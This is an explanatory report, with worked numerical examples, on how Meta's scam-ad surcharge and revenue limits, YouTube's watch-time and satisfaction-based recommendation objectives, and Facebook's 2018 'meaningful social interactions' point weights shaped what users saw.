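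According to the documents, Meta didn't block a small advertiser until it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" got more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

To see what a surcharge can do, suppose four ad places are for sale, each for 1,000 showings, and a suspected scammer bids $12 for each. The highest honest bids for the four places are $4, $6, $8 and $10, and the second-highest are $3, $5, $6 and $8, respectively. The winner of each place pays the lowest bid that would still have won it. Without a surcharge, the scammer wins all four places and pays $4 + $6 + $8 + $10 = $28.

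Now the platform deducts $5 from the scammer's score. The $12 bid counts as $7, which beats only the $4 and $6 bids. The scammer would have to bid at least $9 and $11 to keep those two places, so it pays a total of $20 for them instead of $10. Honest advertisers win the other two places and pay $7 and $8.

| Surcharge | Scam ads shown | Scammer pays | Honest advertisers pay | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
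| None | 4,000 | $28 | $0 | $28 |
| $3 | 3,000 | $27 | $9 | $36 |
| $5 | 2,000 | $20 | $15 | $35 |
| $7 | 1,000 | $11 | $19 | $30 |
| Ban | 0 | $0 | $22 | $22 |

Every surcharge in the table reduces the number of scam ads and earns the platform more than either a ban or no action.

Meta's real surcharge apparently did not raise its total income. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the months after the surcharge began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. According to the documents, the higher prices made up for some of the revenue Meta lost by selling fewer scam ads. Real scammers can lower their bids or leave, whereas the example keeps bids fixed.

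The surcharge also moves some of the victims' money from the scammer to the platform. If 1,000 showings bring the scammer $12, a $5 surcharge cuts its profit in the example from $20 to $4. It still takes $24 from its victims, but $20 of that goes to the platform. A scammer that earned less per showing and bid $8 would win nothing. The scams that remain after a surcharge therefore tend to be those that take the most per showing.

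Personalisation weakens the protection further, because a click on a scam ad raises the predicted CTR, and therefore the ranking score, of similar ads. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them.

Suppose a scammer bids $1 a click, the surcharge lowers the ad's score by $5 per 1,000 showings, and the best rival ad scores $8. For a typical user with a predicted CTR of 1 percent, the scam ad scores $10, or $5 after the surcharge, and loses. For someone who has clicked on similar ads and has a predicted CTR of 3 percent, it scores $30, or $25 after the surcharge, so it still wins for the people most likely to respond.

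### How much fraud, and how much money

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. This category includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as fraud. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later arrived at a lower number, but declined to give it.

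The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* reports that David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, gave a similar reply in March 2026. He said the estimate included ads that did not violate Meta's scam policies. But an ad for an illegal casino could also fit that description, so we can't tell from his reply how many of the ads were legitimate.

A narrower estimate covers "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. For these ads, Meta staff estimated 15 billion showings a day in December 2024 and revenue of about $7 billion a year. If both figures cover the same ads, Meta earned about $1.28 per 1,000 showings.

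Meta says the problem has since shrunk. In November 2025 Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned how much the drop meant, because Meta has a record of ignoring reports. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but people who get no response may stop reporting. A fall in reports is therefore weaker evidence than regular checks of a random sample of ads would be.

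Counts of removed ads are also hard to interpret, because a company can remove more ads either by looking harder for scams or by attracting more of them. Meta removed 134 million scam ads in roughly the first ten months of 2025, which Platformer compared unfavourably with the 415 million that Google removed in 2024.

In October 2024, executives presented Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with what they called a moderate approach, in which Meta would concentrate on countries where it feared regulatory action soon. After the meeting, executives set targets to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

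Meta's total revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025, so revenue from such ads would fall by a smaller percentage than their share of the total. At 7.3 percent of full-year 2025 revenue, such ads would bring in $14.7 billion, about 12 percent less than the 2024 estimate.

### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China bans its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. These companies spent $18.4 billion with Meta in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

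Meta sold most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which earned a commission of roughly 10 percent. It also protected them against mistaken removals. When software flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until a person had reviewed it. The review could take days or never happen, and staff wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to get "massive impressions". Smaller agencies rented access to the protected accounts. To test the system, Horwitz bought ads through such agencies in November 2025. The ads promised a return of 10 percent a week, and more than 20,000 people saw them.

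In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China. In the second half of the year, the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from banned ads fell from 19 to 9 percent. According to a document from late 2024, the team was "asked to pause" after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16 percent.

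Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Meta restored the freeze on new agencies in late 2024, after finding that half the advertising from newly verified agencies broke its rules.

Scammers also adapt, so ending the crackdown may not have caused the whole rebound. But the fall to 9 percent shows that Meta could remove far more of these ads than it usually did. At 2024 revenue, the difference between 9 and 16 percent is about $1.3 billion a year.

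In February 2025 managers dropped the aim of making Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere and chose instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this let Meta focus on the most dangerous scams worldwide. Meta also began paying agencies lower commissions if they brought in too many bad ads.

In May 2025, Meta weighed enforcement against revenue when deciding how to handle 800 accounts that staff found had run $28 million worth of violating ads in a month, mostly under the agencies' protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies. Another answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team first checked that colleagues in charge of ad growth would not object, then proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month. Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

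### Revenue as the guardrail

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers worldwide could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, according to a February document. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit covered revenue lost from blocking scam ads and from blocking harmless ads by mistake. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

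Higher-risk scam ads earned Meta about $3.5 billion every six months. If the $135 million limit counted all revenue from blocked ads, the team could block ads accounting for less than 4 percent of that amount, even if it never blocked an honest ad. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month, so losing two months of their revenue would nearly reach the limit.

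Meta may instead have counted only its net loss, since other ads fill the empty places. In the invented auction, banning the scammer removes the $28 it pays but lowers total income by only $6. Meta's targets fit this reading better. Meta aimed to cut the share of revenue from banned ads from 10.1 to 7.3 percent, and that drop of 2.8 percentage points is nearly 19 times the limit. Either other advertisers would replace much of the money, or the limit was as flexible as Stone said.

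Meta's guardrail limited the revenue it could lose by protecting users, whereas guardrails usually protect users from changes meant to raise clicks or revenue. Yahoo set the same kind of limit when it charged for ad closes, and this worked well because closes fell by a fifth for very little money. Fraud is different because the victims bear most of the cost, and little of it appears in the company's accounts. Agranovich argues that scams are bad for business because they undermine trust in Meta and its ads. If that loss of trust were large and easy to measure, removing scams would pay for itself over time, as cutting poor ads did at Google. The documents instead include a concern that a sudden drop in scam revenue would disrupt Meta's business projections.

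Whether Meta limits lost revenue or the number of scam ads matters most when fraud grows. If the number of scam ads doubles, a team with a fixed limit on lost revenue can give up no more money than before, so many of the extra ads stay up. Under a fixed limit on scam ads, Meta would have to remove the extra ads and accept whatever revenue it lost.

There is a reasonable case for restraining the team, because software makes mistakes and a wrongful block can make a small business lose customers. But Meta could limit wrongful blocks directly. A revenue limit counts money from fraudsters the same as money from legitimate advertisers, so removing the scams that bring in the most revenue uses up the most of the limit.

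Software estimates the probability of fraud, but people at Meta chose the 95 percent threshold, the surcharge and the revenue limit.

### What happened when governments set the price

Meta staff compared the income from scam ads with the likely fines, which they expected to be up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, scam ads with "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent, according to the same document. Stone denied that this was company policy.

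Taiwan required Meta to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. At $1.28 per 1,000 showings, an ad would have to be shown about 140 million times to earn that much, and Taiwan has 23 million people. Meta staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

Taiwan's government says ads for investment scams fell by 96 percent over the following year. Verification was probably only part of the reason, because Taiwan also scanned ads with its own software and opened a portal for complaints. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 percent.

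However, Meta's ad system showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. Staff wrote that revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" and that the harm moved too. Verifying advertisers in every country would have prevented this. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and reduce revenue by up to 4.8 percent, and decided against it. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and other tools had more effect.

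In Japan, Meta found a cheaper way to satisfy officials, who were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads. Staff repeated the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found, and soon the searches turned up almost none. This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the target was a regulator's measure. As Stone pointed out, the deletions removed real scams, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platforms. But they made the searches a poor guide to the ads that nobody had searched for. Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta had feared, and Meta used the method in other countries.

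### Lawsuits and regulation in 2026

After the first Reuters story, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate. The SEC was already examining Meta's ads for financial scams, according to the internal documents. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. In February 2026, two other senators introduced the SCAM Act, which would require social networks to make a reasonable effort to check who their advertisers are.

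In March, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 percent. It said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Ten percent of Meta's 2025 ad revenue is almost $20 billion, more than the disputed estimate of its revenue from all banned ads in 2024. The unverified share could therefore still include many banned ads if Meta misjudges which businesses are low-risk.

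Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May. *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that Meta misled the public by promising to fight scams "aggressively" while protecting its income from them. It also alleges that Meta's AI tools help scammers write ads, and that scammers push up prices for honest advertisers. The invented auction slightly supports the claim about prices. With a $5 surcharge, honest advertisers pay $15 for two places that would cost them $14 if the platform banned the scammer. They also lose the other two places, which harms them more. The county relies largely on reporting by Reuters and other outlets, so its complaint adds little independent evidence about the surcharge or the revenue limit.

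In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. The state Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta knowingly used account data to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond to fraud. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that the state wants Meta to give up its gains from the ads and compensate consumers. Meta called the suit "unfounded", and Stone said the state had ignored the company's work against scams, including the removal of more than 159 million scam ads.

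Facebook users who lost money have brought their own case, which is now before a federal appeals court. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta's argument that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping every misleading item from users. That may be a good defence against a breach-of-contract claim. It does not address whether Meta could have removed more scams, and the figures from China suggest that it could have.

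The largest threat to Meta so far comes from the European Union. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to properly assess the risk of scam ads or take effective measures against them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for example by verifying advertisers, and to make it easier to report large numbers of suspected scams. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026) and can still contest them.

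If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta staff had expected $1 billion in penalties and estimated that the company earned $7 billion a year from higher-risk scam ads.

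## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to viewer satisfaction

YouTube originally recommended the videos that people seemed most likely to click on. In 2012 it began to favour videos that people would watch for longer, and in 2017 it added a prediction of how highly they would rate each video in a survey. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, explains why it made these changes. Arab News reported in November 2017 that recommendations accounted for 70 percent of the time people spent watching YouTube, up from 40 percent in early 2014.

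Three invented videos show how the choice of measure changes what people see. One has a thumbnail, or preview picture, that advertises a tennis final, but the video only shows a fan talking about the match. Another is a long compilation that people watch late at night and often regret watching. The last is a language lesson. The three right-hand columns give totals per 1,000 showings.

| Video | CTR | Minutes per click | Satisfied viewers | Clicks | Minutes | Satisfied minutes |
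|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 10% | 0.5 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Compilation | 5% | 12 | 40% | 50 | 600 | 240 |
| Lesson | 4% | 8 | 90% | 40 | 320 | 288 |

The misleading video wins on clicks, the compilation wins on watch time, and the lesson wins if only satisfied viewers' minutes count.

### Misleading thumbnails and the switch to watch time

Goodrow writes that YouTube learned in 2011 that people often clicked on a video without really watching it. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click through several videos of fans in their bedrooms before finding the match, and the system counted each click as a success. After an earlier change to suggested videos, the creators' blog Will Video for Food remarked that sexy thumbnails seemed "as important as ever". YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) acknowledges that the old system rewarded videos for attracting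 clicks, and mentions "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 to favor watch time over views, and did the same for its search results later that year, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, while total viewing time rose. Some creators lost much of their income. Goodrow told Business Insider about one who had quit a job to make misleading videos and could no longer pay the mortgage.

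YouTube aimed to lengthen the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. It warned creators against shortening videos so that a larger share of viewers would finish them, or lengthening videos to collect more minutes of watch time.

Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe a later version of the system, in which one neural network gathers candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranking network predicts how much watch time each showing will bring. It learns this through weighted logistic regression, a technique that *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog post about the paper, outlines. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which are the clicks divided by the showings without a click. For the language lesson, the odds are 40/960. The weighted version counts each click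 in proportion to the time watched, so the lesson's 40 clicks count as 320:

weighted odds = minutes watched / showings without a click = 320 / 960 ≈ 0.33

The lesson's true average is 320/1,000, or 0.32 minutes per showing. The two figures are close when most showings don't lead to a click.

Clicks still matter under this objective, because watch time per showing is the CTR multiplied by the time watched per click. Wilson's *Clickbait Works! The secret to getting views with the YouTube algorithm* used data that YouTube began giving creators in 2018, and found that CTR was by far the best predictor of how many views a new video got from recommendations. A view normally starts with a click, so CTR would help to predict views under almost any ranking, and the finding doesn't show that YouTube had gone back to rewarding clicks alone. But a creator could still gain from a more tempting thumbnail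 if enough viewers kept watching.

### Long viewing that people regretted

A system that maximises watch time will choose a compilation over a lesson if people watch the compilation for longer. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language on YouTube. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, worried that too many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials were a waste. After watching a speech he thought was particularly good, he also realised that YouTube's data hardly showed how much he liked it.

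In January 2017 YouTube began to use survey answers in its recommendations. According to Arab News, YouTube was surveying nearly 10 percent of users. One version asked people to rate a recently watched video on a five-step scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". YouTube put less emphasis on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because people use them for different reasons. By 2021 the survey used one to five stars, and YouTube counted time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars.

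YouTube continued to use watch time alongside surveys. In late 2017 its chief goal was still to maximise viewing, which also gave it more places to sell ads. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most decisions, including how it paid staff. The company was then working on a measure of "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system with "multiple competing ranking objectives". According to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), one network makes separate predictions about engagement and satisfaction, such as whether a viewer will like a video and how they would rate it. A value model then combines these predictions. Viewers' answers showed which videos they valued, but engineers tuned the model's weights by hand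 and so decided how much those answers counted against viewing time.

### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

Very few views come with a survey response. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a large platform, about 2 percent of surveys got a response and only one in thousands of recorded interactions had a rating. The paper, by a team mostly from Google, does not name the platform, but YouTube uses a similar measure of satisfaction.

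The team trained a model on the ratings, then used it to predict how satisfied every other viewer would be. The model receives a summary of the viewer's history, along with the item, its creator and the time spent on it. The team counted four or five stars as satisfied and anything lower as unsatisfied. Most of the ratings were high, so a model could be right most of the time by predicting that everyone was satisfied. The team therefore gave low ratings several times as much weight as high ones in training, then rescaled the predictions to match the real share of satisfied viewers. YouTube describes a similar process and keeps some survey answers out of the training data to check how accurate the predictions are.

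Christakopoulou and colleagues also analysed more than two million rated interactions. People who finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently. When the model could use only one fact about an interaction, the time spent was less informative than the identity of the item. Watch time therefore leaves out much of what people report when asked.

The people who answer surveys aren't typical, however. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found that satisfied users were more likely to respond. Suppose 5,000 viewers liked a video and 5,000 did not, and 3 percent of the satisfied viewers and 1 percent of the others respond. The company gets 150 good ratings and 50 bad ones, so 75 percent of viewers appear satisfied when only half are.

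The usual correction gives each answer a weight of one divided by the probability of getting it. Each good rating then represents about 33 people and each bad one 100, which restores the even split. But a company must estimate these probabilities from what it knows about the viewer, the video and the situation. If two people look identical in the data and the dissatisfied one is less likely to answer, the correction will miss the difference. The team also limited how large the weights could get, which made training more stable but left some of the bias. Even so, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying viewing in a live test, especially among people who seldom answered surveys.

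A rating also records only one moment. *Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) lists this as a general weakness of surveys, along with low response rates. Someone might enjoy each of ten videos and still regret the evening, or realise only a month later how useful a lecture was. Low response rates remain a problem, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes satisfaction data as extremely sparse and hard to combine reliably with the much larger amount of behavioural data.

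### Reinforcement learning and the new ranking formula

Reinforcement learning trains software to choose the actions that bring the largest total reward over time. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) applies it to one of the systems that gather candidate videos at YouTube. A video earns a reward only if the viewer clicks on it, and the amount depends on what the viewer does. The total covers the next four to ten hours, so the system can learn to recommend a video because of what people watch after it.

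The difficulty is that the training data come from older recommendations. Suppose the old system showed a popular video to 90 people, who watched for two minutes each, and an obscure one to 10 people, who watched for five. The logs contain 180 minutes for the popular video and only 50 for the obscure one. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues multiplied each recorded reward by

new system's chance of recommending the video / old system's chance

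If the new system starts with a 50 percent chance for each, the totals become 100 minutes for the popular video and 250 for the obscure one. In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most recommended videos.

Total viewing time did not clearly change, but people watched 0.53 percent more videos, which the team took as a sign that viewers were enjoying themselves more. A further correction, for recommending several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85 percent but lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16 percent, which the team also considered an improvement. Both versions of the system in each test had the same reward, so the gains came from optimizing it more effectively and are weak evidence that people were more satisfied.

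The 2025 paper by Christakopoulou and colleagues changed the reward itself. If s is the predicted probability that the viewer will be satisfied, then

reward = engagement × s if s is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

In the table, the lesson would keep 90 percent of its minutes and the compilation would get no reward. The cut-off mattered in practice, because multiplying by s alone did not clearly increase satisfying engagement. But engineers had to choose the cut-off, and it creates odd comparisons. Two minutes of viewing with a 76 percent chance of satisfaction get more reward than an hour with a 74 percent chance, which gets none.

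In a test that lasted more than a month, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23 percent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 percent. Both figures rely on a separate model's predictions of survey answers, which could share the same errors. Direct evidence also suggested an improvement, as one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89 percent and people dismissed 3.03 percent fewer items.

YouTube has also replaced its main ranking formula, whose weights engineers used to set through Bayesian optimisation. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe the new system, which YouTube introduced on the page where people watch a video, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. Its main reward is satisfaction with the videos people watch. If that were the only goal, the best order would come from this score:

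score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

P(leave) is the probability that the viewer will leave the list when they reach the video. Lift is the extra reward the system expects, now and later, if the viewer clicks instead of leaving. Suppose two videos each have a 4 percent chance of a click. The first has a lift of 10 and a P(leave) of 1 percent, so it scores 8. The second has a lift of 12 but a P(leave) of 4 percent, so it scores 6 and ranks lower.

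The lift is a comparison because someone who leaves one page may come back to YouTube through another. When the team treated leaving as worth nothing, satisfaction from recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2 percent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent. A team judged only on its own page would have wrongly chosen that version. The new formula raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent at launch, and the version that accounts for leaving added 0.66 percent.

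YouTube also has secondary goals, which Wu and colleagues do not name. The software adjusts the weights on these goals to keep the ranking score's correlation with each one at or above a set minimum. This made the trade-offs much more stable. One change to the network's design shifted a secondary measure by 13.15 percent under fixed weights, but by only 1.46 percent under the new method. People no longer have to set every weight directly, but they still choose the minimums and use live experiments to tune the settings for these constraints.

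### Racy, tabloid and borderline videos

In 2017, Goodrow acknowledged a problem with satisfaction surveys. People who think the moon landings were faked may rate a video about the hoax as one of the best they have seen, and the system will then recommend it more widely. "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth," said Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who became a critic of the company. In the invented example, a hoax video shown to likely believers might have a CTR of 5 percent, a watch time of eight minutes and a satisfaction rate of 90 percent. It would score 360 satisfied minutes, compared with 288 for the lesson.

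YouTube handles this problem mainly with rules that override the ranking objective. In 2011 it built classifiers (models that sort items into categories) to keep racy or violent videos out of recommendations. Racy thumbnails still had an advantage after that, since YouTube was still giving them as an example in 2012. In 2015 it demoted sensational tabloid videos, and in 2016 it began removing videos that seemed likely to show minors in risky situations from recommendations.

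In 2019 YouTube began to demote borderline videos, including conspiracy theories and false cures for cancer. Human evaluators use published guidelines to judge whether videos are misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, with help from medical and other experts on some subjects. YouTube trains a model on their judgements and uses it to assess every video on the site. For news, evaluators also judge how authoritative videos are, and YouTube promotes those with higher scores.

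When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with having no limits. As with Google's cuts to poor search ads, improving the content seems to have helped the business.

The evidence on borderline videos is harder to interpret. After the 2019 change, Americans spent 70 percent less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. YouTube had extended the policy to other countries by March 2021 and reports a drop there too. Goodrow argues that borderline content is no more engaging than other videos on average, satisfies very few viewers and loses ad revenue because many advertisers avoid it. But a personalised system can find the few people who will watch such a video, however unpopular it is with everyone else. A 70 percent fall means that, two years after adding satisfaction surveys,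 YouTube was generating more than three times as much of this viewing as it did following the change.

YouTube's goal in 2021 was to keep recommendation-driven views of borderline videos below 0.5 percent of all views. The company's own evaluators and classifiers decide which videos count as borderline, so any they miss would not be included in that figure.

A survey can also ask directly about offensive content. *USM* (2024) describes a system that shows surveys in a feed, predicts negative answers for other users and uses the predictions in ranking. In live tests, the rates at which users reported sexual or inappropriate content fell by 1.44 to 3.9 percent. The method would miss a hoax video that its audience likes, because it only catches material that bothers viewers.

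### Audits, user choice and the "dislike" button

Outside researchers cannot see YouTube's ranking scores, so many of them study its recommendations with sock puppets, which are automated profiles that behave like users. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) examines short videos from one such experiment for signs of unsafe content. In April and May 2023, researchers created 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok that posed as 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds and 16-year-olds struggling with their mental health. The platforms recommended 4,492 different short videos, but only 4,310 of them could be downloaded for the later study that October. If the platforms deleted some of the missing videos for breaking their rules, the study understates how much unsafe material the profiles received.

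Audits in smaller languages matter because YouTube's best-known figure, the 70 percent drop, covers only the United States. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) lists a study of online harm whose title quotes someone who searched for a religious song in Amharic and got sexual content. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) ran sock puppets on computers in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as their preferred language, and recorded the videos YouTube offered on the home page, in search, beside each video and through autoplay.

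Sock puppet accounts can show what YouTube offers someone who behaves in a certain way, but not how many real people behave that way. Goodrow cites independent studies that found YouTube was not steering people towards extreme videos. He says the news and political videos people watch reflect preferences that also appear in their other online habits.

People choosing extreme videos for themselves would produce that pattern, but recommendations could also contribute to it if YouTube selects videos using people's browsing on other sites. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) sets out an experiment to test whether YouTube does this. Each sock puppet starts with a fresh browser and watches a sports video on YouTube. It then visits 20 articles from one of five groups: extreme left, left, right, extreme right or misinformation. A control group visits none. The researchers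 compare the YouTube home page before and after the browsing, so any political shift that the control group doesn't share would have to come from the browsing.

YouTube decides how strongly to respond to viewers' choices, even if those choices explain most of what people watch. Viewers can push back by pressing "dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or by removing a video from their watch history. YouTube counts all of these as signals, but most people rarely use such buttons, according to the 2025 paper by Christakopoulou and colleagues. A button could therefore work perfectly for those who press it but barely change what everyone else sees. To test a button properly, researchers would need pairs of profiles with the same history, and would press the button after an unwanted video on only one profile in each pair.

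YouTube has never published how much each signal counts, as OutlierKit, a company that sells tools to creators, points out. On September 1, 2026, YouTube told creators that no single metric decides how a video does. OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* (2026) reports that the system considers click-through rate, watch time, likes, dislikes, comments and surveys together, and weighs them differently for each person and device. A dislike may therefore affect one viewer's recommendations much more than another's, so a test on a few profiles can't establish how well the dislike button works for everyone.

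## Facebook's News Feed: points for likes, comments and angry reactions

Facebook's News Feed is the personalised list of posts that people see when they open Facebook. In January 2018, the company changed the goal it gave the feed's managers from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. Facebook called this "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it by assigning points to likes, comments and other actions.

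Most of what outsiders know about the points comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, which draws on a former member of Facebook's safety staff, cautions that the documents are easy to misread because of the company's internal "posting culture". One employee's post is not necessarily a company finding.

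### A formula built in a month

People commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook during 2017. They had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Staff never fully explained the fall in engagement, but suspected that video and other professional material was part of the problem.

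In public, Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason, citing research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change. The two reasons are compatible because, as an employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 about their method. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that who responded mattered more than how they responded. Many people cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

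Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many extra posts people would write after each kind of feedback. Facebook therefore based its weights partly on data, but the experiments measured how much people would post, which was what the company cared about. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the note does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

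For the first half of 2018, the points were:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. A reshare or message could also qualify if it included a photo or video. A reply to an event invitation earned 15 points according to Metz, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 or 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

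Facebook judged the News Feed by its point total and ranked posts to make that total as high as possible. Two invented posts, each shown 1,000 times, illustrate what the points reward. One is a friend's photo of a new puppy, and the other accuses the mayor of lying about a tax.

| Post | Likes | Reactions | Plain reshares | Significant comments | All actions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
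| Puppy | 100 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 116 | 280 |
| Mayor | 30 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 85 | 680 |

More people respond to the puppy post, so it would win if every action counted the same. Under the 2018 points, the mayor post wins easily, and 450 of its 680 points come from 15 comments. A six-word comment calling the mayor a crook adds as many points as a comment congratulating the puppy's owner.

The closeness multiplier can reverse this result. If the people arguing about the mayor are strangers, the mayor post keeps only 204 points and falls below the puppy post. If they belong to the same group, it keeps 340 and stays ahead. The formula therefore gave some protection against quarrels between strangers, less against quarrels within groups and none against quarrels between friends.

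By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and, in most cases, raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz describes a November 2019 note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed, along with revenue, among the measures that rose in 2018.

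But Facebook found in April 2018 that the new goal had reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was balancing MSI with more video in 11 countries. In surveys that summer, many users also said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions, "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", in 2016. From 2017, engineers gave each of them five times the weight of a like, because they thought a reaction took an extra step and showed stronger feeling. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, also found that Facebook often gave high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt.

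Nieman Lab (2021) quotes an early message in which one employee asked whether the five points would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". A staff member also warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to how Merrill and Oremus presented the story, since Facebook gave all five reactions the same weight and did not single out anger. That correction is fair, but equal weighting is also a judgement that an angry face is as good a sign as a heart that the user wants more posts like this one. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although Facebook's ranking would then show them more of it.

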